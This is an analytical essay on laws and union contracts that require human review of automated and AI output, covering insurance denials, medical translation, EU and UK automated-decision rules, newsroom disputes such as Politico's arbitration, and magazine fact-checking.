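The law sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for a review. An insurer must normally decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient is in serious danger. Suppose an insurer denies 60,000 requests a year. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, a year's work for roughly six full-time doctors. At 1.2 seconds each, they would take 20 hours. At either speed, the insurer could meet the deadlines and put a licensed doctor's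 name on every letter.

The second insurer would still be breaking the law, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but the violation would be hard to prove. Insurers must give the regulator their written procedures, explain the clinical reasons for each denial and open their software to inspection. The regulator checks compliance during periodic visits and can impose a penalty for each failure. But California does not expressly require insurers to record which documents the reviewer opened or for how long. If the software keeps such a log, an inspector could learn more from it than from thousands of signed letters.

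One clause requires a written denial sent to the patient's doctor to include the reviewer's name and direct telephone number. A doctor who suspects that nobody read the file can then call the reviewer and ask about it, much as an auditor would in the oral examinations proposed for AI-written code. Reviewers who expect such calls have a reason to read carefully, at least if doctors have time to make them.

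The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill, according to the association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with*. Doctors benefit when insurers pay for their treatments, so their support is not neutral evidence that the law improves decisions. That interest also gives an organised group a reason to complain when an insurer ignores the law.

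Four more states passed related laws in 2025, and all of them had taken effect by July 2026. American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes what they require:

| State | Main requirement when an insurer refuses care | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The medical director reviews each medical-necessity denial individually and uses independent judgement | How long the review takes |
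| Maryland | AI may not replace a clinician's judgement, and insurers report every quarter whether they used it in denials | Whether the clinician read the file |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial, and insurers disclose their use of it | How much a person must contribute |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | When administrative support becomes part of the decision |

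Arizona's wording addresses batch signing most directly, because a director who approves 50 denials with one click has not reviewed them individually. Nebraska's is the easiest to satisfy with a formality, since an insurer can claim that a person's brief look was part of the basis for the decision. Maryland's reports could help regulators notice an insurer whose denials rise after it adopts new software.

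State insurance laws also don't cover many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely shields these plans from state regulation. So the same doctor might have to follow California's rule for one patient but not the next.

### Translators who check medical text

A 2024 US federal regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review some machine translations in health care. The requirement applies when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. A hospital that uses software to translate discharge instructions would normally need a translator to check them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's gender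 identity provisions, but the ruling did not concern translation.

The translator must be proficient in both languages, know the necessary vocabulary and follow professional ethics. The regulation doesn't require a licence or examination, so an inspector has less evidence to check than with a doctor or a pilot. It also sets no minimum time or rate of pay. A hospital could technically comply while paying so little that the translator has to rush, as some agencies have done with post-editing.

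The federal health department's civil rights office enforces the rule, largely by investigating complaints. But a patient who can't read English can't compare the translation with the original. If a wrong dose looks plausible, the patient may follow it and never learn why the medicine did harm. Having a second translator regularly check a sample of translations would find such mistakes much more reliably than complaints.

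### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers a much wider range of decisions. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

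Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add nominal human review. If software rejects a loan and an employee clicks "confirm", the lender can argue that a person took part and that Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidelines call for more than a token gesture, by a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts can also examine what the reviewer actually did. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing some drivers, so Article 22 applied.

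The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. SCHUFA gave a bank a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

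This test depends on what the person at the bank does with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. A bank could use its override rate to show that its staff exercise judgement, but the ruling does not specify how many overrides are enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automation easier to justify, but it could also make companies more honest about it, because a lender that can legally automate a decision has less reason to pay an employee to click "confirm".

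### The AI Act and the British test

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Builders must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it fails, reject its output and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

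This covers more of what a reviewer needs than Article 22 does. A lender that gives its staff no way to reject a score would clearly fall short. But "support" is vague, and an employer could train its reviewers well and then give them 3,000 items a day. Telling reviewers about automation bias also does little if they don't have time to look for errors.

The act is much more specific about one use, identifying people from a distance by their face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

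Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay would make people affected by these systems wait longer for the protection.

Britain took a different approach in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A decision with only a nominal reviewer should therefore count as solely automated. But the act allows most solely automated decisions, as long as people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene.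 It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The British law therefore has a stricter definition but a weaker restriction. A person may get no human review unless they ask for it, and the small number of appeals in Michigan suggests that few people will ask. But an employer gains less by pretending that a person made the decision.

### Green's objection to human oversight

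Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could catch an algorithm's mistakes. He found little support for this in the research he reviewed. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they override it, they are often wrong.

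Green also argues that the requirement makes a bad system easier to adopt. Suppose an agency wants to buy software that falsely accuses one person in ten. Legislators might reject the software if no human reviewed its accusations. If the agency promises that an employee will check every one, they may approve it, even though the employee will catch only a few of the errors. The agency can then blame the employee for the rest, and the vendor can claim that its product only gives advice.

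Michigan's record supports part of this argument, because the agency later reversed many fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part. But it reversed findings the computer made alone almost twice as often, which suggests that weak human review can still be better than none and that it would be a mistake to remove the reviewers and keep the software.

People can also oversee machines reasonably well under good conditions. In Sweden's breast screening trial, radiologists did not simply obey the software. They had expertise and the original images, and the researchers measured their results. This is consistent with Green's complaint that policies assume such conditions without checking for them.

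In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person can make a system worse, but point out that people do more than correct errors. A person can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat someone with dignity. A patient may reasonably want to discuss a denial with a doctor even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide which of these jobs they want a person to do, then design the rest of the system so that the person can do them.

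Green would still have algorithms supervised, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead. An agency could treat this as paperwork too, especially if it wrote its own evidence. But aircraft certification already works somewhat like this, because a manufacturer has to test whether the crew can do its job before an airline may carry passengers.

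### Which rules resist nominal review

The rules differ most in what an inspector can verify and in whether anyone protects the reviewer's time:

| Rule | Who must act | Who enforces it | Protection for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline crews | Two trained pilots on every flight | Aviation regulator | Workload tests before approval |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed clinician, before a denial | State insurance regulators | Maximum deadlines only |
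| US medical translation rule | A qualified translator, after the software | Federal civil rights office | None |
| EU Article 22 | A person with real influence, or one who intervenes on request | Data protection authorities and courts | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A trained person who can override the system | National market regulators | A general duty to support the overseer |
| British test | A person with meaningful involvement, or one who intervenes on request | Data protection regulator and courts | None |

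The airline rules are the hardest to evade. An empty seat is obvious, the regulator has tested the workload, and pilots must keep proving their skill. Pilots are also on the aircraft, which gives them a reason to pay attention that no insurance reviewer has. The second pilot may still not be watching at a given moment, but these conditions make it unlikely that the second pilot is there in name only.

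California's and Arizona's insurance rules come next because they specify what the reviewer must do as well as who signs. Article 22 and the British test can defeat a sham review in court, but most people who receive an automated refusal will not sue. Article 14 could become stronger than either if regulators use the logs to check workloads. The translation rule is probably the easiest to satisfy with a token review, because the qualification is loose and patients can't see the errors.

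Lawmakers could strengthen the insurance rules by capping the number of denials a doctor can sign in a day, like the cap on cervical slides. This would be more flexible than setting a minimum time for each denial, which would waste time on simple cases such as duplicate requests. If the cap were 60 denials in an eight-hour day, each would get eight minutes on average, and the doctor could spend one minute on an easy case and half an hour on a hard one. The cap would make denials more expensive but not approvals, so insurers might pay for some treatments that patients don't need, and premiums could rise. A state could start with a generous cap and have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials to see whether a lower cap would prevent enough mistakes to justify the cost.

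## What has protected human editing in newsrooms

US law doesn't require newspapers to employ editors, though it does require airlines to put two pilots in the cockpit. Where publishers have been required to have a person review software's output before publication, the requirement has usually come from a contract with a journalists' union. Union members are well placed to enforce such a rule because they see the results. A reporter who opens the homepage may well notice a story that nobody edited, whereas a patient can't tell how long a doctor spent on an insurance claim.

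### Politico

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News unionized in 2021 with the NewsGuild, the largest American journalists' union. NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract* says their first contract took 20 months to negotiate and covers three years. Members ratified it in 2024. Politico must give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. A second rule requires AI that assists with newsgathering to comply "with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics" and have human oversight, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*, which describes the rule as company policy.

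Politico soon released two products that tested these clauses. One, Live Summaries, put AI-written coverage at the top of the homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union said Politico quietly removed these errors instead of publishing corrections.

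The second product, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI so that subscribers to its professional service could generate policy reports under Politico's brand. Some reports treated Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. The tool also invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

An arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides had agreed in advance to accept, heard the dispute on 11 July 2025. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). He argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers did not review its output. But he said he would not publish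 the faulty reports as articles, because they did not reflect reality.

Part of this defence is circular, because it uses the lack of review to show that no review was necessary. A better argument is that subscribers might have understood Report-Builder as a tool like a search engine, whose results nobody edits. But a search engine doesn't usually present its results as a newspaper's own report, with a headline and citations to its journalists' work.

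On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both products had broken the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had given no proper notice, published the summaries without human editing and released the reports without editorial review. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that the arbitrator also called some of Report-Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd". Most of these details come from the side that won, but Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025) includes the full statement in which Politico's leaders told staff that they respected the decision.

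In MediaPost's slightly different account of the live coverage, the tool was under editorial control but updated its text so fast that editors could barely keep up. If so, Politico had nominal review, whereas the arbitrator found none, but readers would have seen much the same errors either way.

The arbitrator wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work, but did not rule out AI in general. The arbitrator also read the oversight clause broadly, since neither product gathered news in the ordinary sense. Arbitrators don't have to follow one another's decisions, so a union elsewhere with the same wording in its contract could lose.

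After months of negotiation over a remedy, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The ruling had come 15 months after the first summaries appeared. That was faster than the 52 months it took to stop Robodebt, but too late for readers of convention coverage, who needed a correction the same evening.

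An oversight clause can amount to a ban when a product creates its text on demand. Report-Builder generated each report only when a subscriber asked for it, so an editor would have had to read it while the subscriber waited. In the Associated Press article *More complex by the day* (Bauder, 2026), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, raised a similar problem with chatbots that answer readers' questions. Publishers who want such products have a strong reason to keep oversight clauses out of their contracts.

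### What other contracts say

Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Bauder that 57 of the union's 283 contracts with American news organisations mentioned AI in early 2026. By July he put the number with explicit AI provisions at 85 to 90, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). That would be about 30 per cent if the total had not changed. The figures don't show how many contracts require human review, since an AI provision may promise only notice, training or a committee that meets twice a year.

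The contracts that do call for human involvement differ in who could serve as a reviewer. The 2024 agreement at the digital publisher Ziff Davis required editing but didn't restrict what AI could be used for, according to Nieman Lab, which reports on the news industry. Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* describes a promise the union won at G/O Media the same year, and NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* quotes the rule at The New Republic, a political magazine.

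| Employer | What the rule covers | Who must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Any content that generative AI creates | "human beings with editing responsibilities" |
| G/O Media | Stories, images and graphics made with AI | Editorial staff, who must evaluate them |
| Politico | AI that assists with newsgathering | A human overseer of no stated rank or skill |
| The New Republic | Editorial work | Union members, who may use AI as a "complementary tool" but not the main one |
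| McClatchy in the Northwest (union proposal) | Any content that generative AI creates | "human beings" |

The Ziff Davis wording is the strongest on review because it covers everything the software creates and requires a reviewer "with editing responsibilities." McClatchy crossed a nearly identical sentence out of its draft contract in January 2026, but that sentence lacked those three words, so almost any employee could have done the review. None of the wording in the table sets a minimum review time or a workload limit, so Ziff Davis could have an editor approve 300 AI articles a day and still comply with the review wording.

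Publishers object that a contract lasts for years while the technology changes every few months. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom whose staff held a one-day strike over AI and other issues in April 2026, said it would be a mistake to "freeze editorial decisions" in a contract. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* struck out or altered most of its union's AI proposals that same month, including one requiring human oversight of any AI use. Yet the *Times*'s own editorial principles already forbid staff to use generative AI without human guidance and review.

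The objection is persuasive against a ban on particular tools, which may look foolish in two years, but less so against a rule that somebody must read an article before publication, since the *Times* says it does this already. Putting the rule in a contract would change little now, but the paper would need the union's agreement to stop later. Bryan Clark, who bargains for the union at the *Idaho Statesman*, told the Columbia Journalism Review that McClatchy's AI policy in Miami was "not necessarily terrible", but that the company could change it whenever it liked.

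Most American journalists have no contract of this kind. CJR cites a Pew survey in which about one in six belonged to a union in 2022. If the NewsGuild's contracts are typical and each covers a similar number of people, about 5 per cent of journalists have any AI provisions in their contracts. The share could be higher, because large newsrooms are probably more likely to have won such provisions.

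### Bylines and grievances at McClatchy

When McClatchy's AI tool spread through the chain in early 2026, unions at the *Miami Herald*, the *Sacramento Bee*, the *Kansas City Star*, the *Idaho Statesman* and several Washington papers filed contract grievances. They argued that McClatchy owed them advance notice of major new technology, normally 30 days, according to Mills Rodrigo.

Reporters also refused to let the company put their names on the AI versions of their stories, and managers in many newsrooms agreed. According to CJR, the label then came to depend on whether the newsroom had a union. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which has none, an AI version carries the line "Reporting by" and the reporter's name. At the unionized *Sacramento Bee*, it names the editor instead. Kathy Vetter, a McClatchy executive, told staff that it hurt to see AI get the credit for their hard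 work. The reporters did supply the facts, but a byline also suggests to readers that the reporter stands behind the text.

The byline strike did not keep any article off the website, but it may have had some effect on review, because an editor whose name appears on a story has a personal reason to read it first, if there is time. The protest was also risky for reporters. In Idaho, where managers tracked page views, staff feared that colleagues who allowed their names on AI stories would appear more productive.

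None of this stopped the September layoffs. A notice clause gives a union time to object and bargain, but usually leaves the final decision to the employer. Even a clause that bars layoffs caused by AI, like The New Republic's, requires someone to show that AI was the cause. McClatchy told its Idaho union that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages, but that doesn't establish that they were due to AI. The company's unions also have to bargain through separate regional guilds, so a protection won at one paper doesn't extend to the others.

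### The advertisements that printers set twice

A union can also win a rule that protects its members' work and does nothing for readers. In the first half of the twentieth century, advertisers often sent newspapers a ready-made mould from which the paper could cast a printing plate without setting any type. The International Typographical Union had a rule that its members must still set the type for local advertisements of this kind, and many newspapers accepted it in their contracts. Printers called this work "bogus" and did it when other work was slack. A proofreader read the type and the printer corrected the mistakes, then they threw the type away because the advertisement had already run.

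Newspaper publishers argued that this broke a federal law against making employers pay for work that nobody does. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. NLRB* (1953), because the printers did the work, even if it was useless.

The proofreaders had enough time and skill to review every reset advertisement carefully, but their corrections could not reach readers. Someone who looked only at their records would have missed this. The rule protected jobs for a while and gave the union something to bargain with. In 1974 the New York local let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate their typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees for about 1,800 printers. The guarantees kept those printers in work, but the papers did not have to replace them as they retired.

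One way to tell the two aims apart is to ask whether readers would get a different text if the worker skipped the task. They would at Ziff Davis, if its editors do what the contract requires, but skipping the bogus type in a composing room would not have changed what readers saw. Protecting jobs can still help review indirectly by keeping people available to do it. The *Idaho Statesman* had one editor left after the layoffs, and a clause requiring that editor to approve every AI story would not have given them time to read the stories.

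The union at Politico said it represented more than 270 journalists in December 2025 and more than 225 when it announced the agreement in 2026. It did not explain the difference, but if the newsroom shrank, the union's victory over the AI products did not prevent that.

### New York's FAIR News Act

A law could require human review even in newsrooms without a union. In July 2025 Patricia Fahy, a Democratic state senator in New York, introduced such a bill. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would have required a "human worker" with authority to "approve, deny, or modify" AI output to review it before publication. The rule would have applied to any story, image or recording that generative AI had created in whole or in material part.

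This provided for two of the properties that a review layer needs, coverage and authority. It set no requirements for time, skill or independence, so the person who prompted the software could have approved the result a few seconds later. The same bill would also have barred publishers from using AI in ways that led to job losses or reduced hours.

The bill no longer contained either provision when the legislature passed it in June 2026. Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports that the final version deals only with labels, requiring publishers to clearly mark news that AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The Senate passed the bill 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

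The CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union, had backed the bill partly because it required human involvement. Schleuss also supported the narrower final version, arguing that newsrooms now write their own AI rules, can change them at will, and face no penalty for ignoring them. His complaint is fair, since McClatchy removed its guidelines from the *Miami Herald* site. But the final bill would enforce only disclosure to readers, so a publisher could fully comply by labeling an article that nobody had read.

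Press-freedom groups opposed even that. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that it would force publishers to adopt the state's preferred message on a disputed subject and let courts order them to stop publishing unlabelled material. *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, adds that the fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones would be hardest on small outlets. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who sympathises with calls for regulation, objected that nobody knows how much AI help is "substantial".

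These objections apply even more strongly to the review requirement that legislators dropped. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, partly because it intruded on editors' work. A law that tells a newspaper who must approve its articles intrudes further than one that requires a label. A union contract avoids this problem because the publisher agrees to its terms and the state doesn't dictate them.

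The bill's one exemption from labeling is for news that qualifies for copyright, which in the United States depends on how much creative work a person contributed. An editor might therefore remove the need for a label by rewriting an AI draft in livelier language, but not by spending two hours confirming that every fact is right and changing nothing.

On 1 October, the FAIR News Act was still awaiting a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul, who has until 31 December to sign or veto it. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI systems warn users that their answers might be wrong. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she thought it too broad and a possible breach of free-speech protections. That bill had also passed almost unanimously, so the large majorities for the FAIR News Act don't guarantee her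 signature. But her main complaint was that the vetoed bill covered all generative AI regardless of context, including fiction and art, whereas the FAIR News Act is limited to news media.

### Europe's exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, due to apply from 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper already has a publisher who is responsible for its contents, so in practice it only has to provide the review or editorial control.

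The exemption gives publishers a reason to review, at least if labels put readers off. Benjamin Toff, a journalism researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Bauder that most Americans want to know when AI has written a story but trust the story less once they are told. In the earlier example, a $10 review saves a publisher that bears a quarter of its losses $3 per article, which is $7 less than the review costs. If a label would cost the publisher more than $7 per article in lost readers and advertising, the exemption would make the review worth paying for.

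Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, a publisher might avoid labeling an article as AI-generated by paying an editor 50 cents to glance at it for 30 seconds. The rule's value therefore depends on what a regulator accepts as proof, and the act doesn't define "human review" or "editorial control". Because either one is enough, a publisher might argue that it exercises editorial control by choosing the software and approving its instructions, even if nobody reads the individual articles.

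In December 2025, the first draft of a voluntary code of practice for the European Commission suggested that publishers wanting the exemption record who held editorial responsibility, what staff and procedures they used for review, when someone approved the text, and which version that person approved. These records would expose a publisher with no reviewers, but would not show how long a reviewer had an article open before approving it.

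A regulator could also ask how long each article was open and how many articles each editor approved in a day, without telling editors what to write. The maximum fine, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a large company, is high enough to give publishers a reason to answer. But these checks would not catch mistakes made in good faith. Journalists at the *Sacramento Bee* reviewed the AI version of the Swalwell story, and it was still published with a confused sentence. In Europe, that version would very probably have qualified for the exemption.

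### Magazines that kept their checkers

For generations, some magazines have paid people to check facts, though no law requires it. *The New Yorker* started doing so in 1927, after it published a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay that was full of mistakes. Its checkers get the writer's notes and recordings, look up what they can, and phone the people in the story to confirm what it says about them, which copy editors rarely have time to do.

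The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* had one of the largest fact-checking departments in the world, with about 60 people, but its reporter Claas Relotius still invented characters, scenes and quotations for years. He had won several of Germany's most important journalism prizes by the time the magazine revealed the fraud in December 2018. The magazine said he had made up parts of at least 14 of the nearly 60 articles he wrote there.

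The checkers mostly compared articles with the magazine's archive and other published sources. This works well for the population of a city or the date of a battle, but it can't disprove a private conversation, and the checkers did not normally phone the people involved. As a result, they relied on Relotius himself for the facts he was inventing.

Even so, Der Spiegel's fact-checkers missed errors they could have found. In a 2017 article about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, Relotius described a nonexistent sign at the edge of town telling Mexicans to keep out. Two residents later published a long list of the article's errors, including the town's share of the vote for Donald Trump, which was a matter of public record. An internal commission reported in 2019 that the magazine's checking had serious gaps and that editors had been slow to act on warnings.

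Juan Moreno, a fellow reporter, exposed Relotius. Moreno doubted parts of an article they had written together about a militia on the Mexican border, but his editors at first sided with Relotius. While in the United States on another assignment, Moreno found two of the men Relotius claimed to have interviewed, and they said they had never met him.

Phoning sources at random would have been a cheap way to look for invented stories. If the checkers had contacted the main sources in one article in ten, they would have had a 77 per cent chance of testing at least one of the 14 inventions. At one in five, the chance would have been 96 per cent. The call would still have had to expose the lie, which is likely when the source doesn't exist or has never heard of the reporter. When a reporter makes things up repeatedly, finding one case leads to the others.

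*Rolling Stone* had skilled checkers with time to work, but its checking failed in 2014 because they lacked the authority to stop publication. That year the magazine published an account of a gang rape at the University of Virginia that it later retracted. A review by Columbia University's journalism school found that a checker had pressed editors to tell readers that the magazine had never reached one of the accuser's friends, who appeared in the story under a false name. The editors decided they were comfortable leaving that out.

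### Reputation, libel and subscriptions

Magazines keep checkers partly because they fear libel suits. A jury awarded a university administrator $3 million over the *Rolling Stone* article, and the magazine later paid a fraternity $1.65 million to settle another case. But newspapers face the same libel law and still cut their copy desks. Fear of libel also can't explain why *The New Yorker* checks its cartoons and poems, which seldom defame anyone. Checking can even hurt a publisher in court, because a checker's unanswered question in the margin is evidence that somebody had doubts.

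Subscription income explains more, mainly because a national magazine can spread the cost of checking over many readers. If a checker spends a week on a long article at a cost of $1,500, that comes to 0.15 cents per subscriber for a magazine with a million subscribers, and 30 cents for a local newspaper with 5,000. The magazine also publishes far fewer articles, and its readers need them less urgently.

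A reputation for accuracy helps bring in those subscriptions. Readers can't tell whether a magazine has checked a given date, but they can know that it employs people to check dates, which partly solves Akerlof's problem of invisible quality. *The New Yorker*'s checkers are famous enough to serve as advertising. But a reputation can also make people complacent. Editors at *Der Spiegel* probably found Relotius's perfect scenes easier to believe because they assumed a department of 60 had checked them.

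*Newsweek* shows that these motives aren't always enough. It had a national readership, a reputation to lose and reason to fear libel suits, but it closed its checking department in 1996. In 2012 it ran a cover story by the historian Niall Ferguson that critics attacked for misleading claims about the cost of President Obama's health care law. A spokesman said that the magazine, like other news organisations, relied on its writers to submit accurate material.
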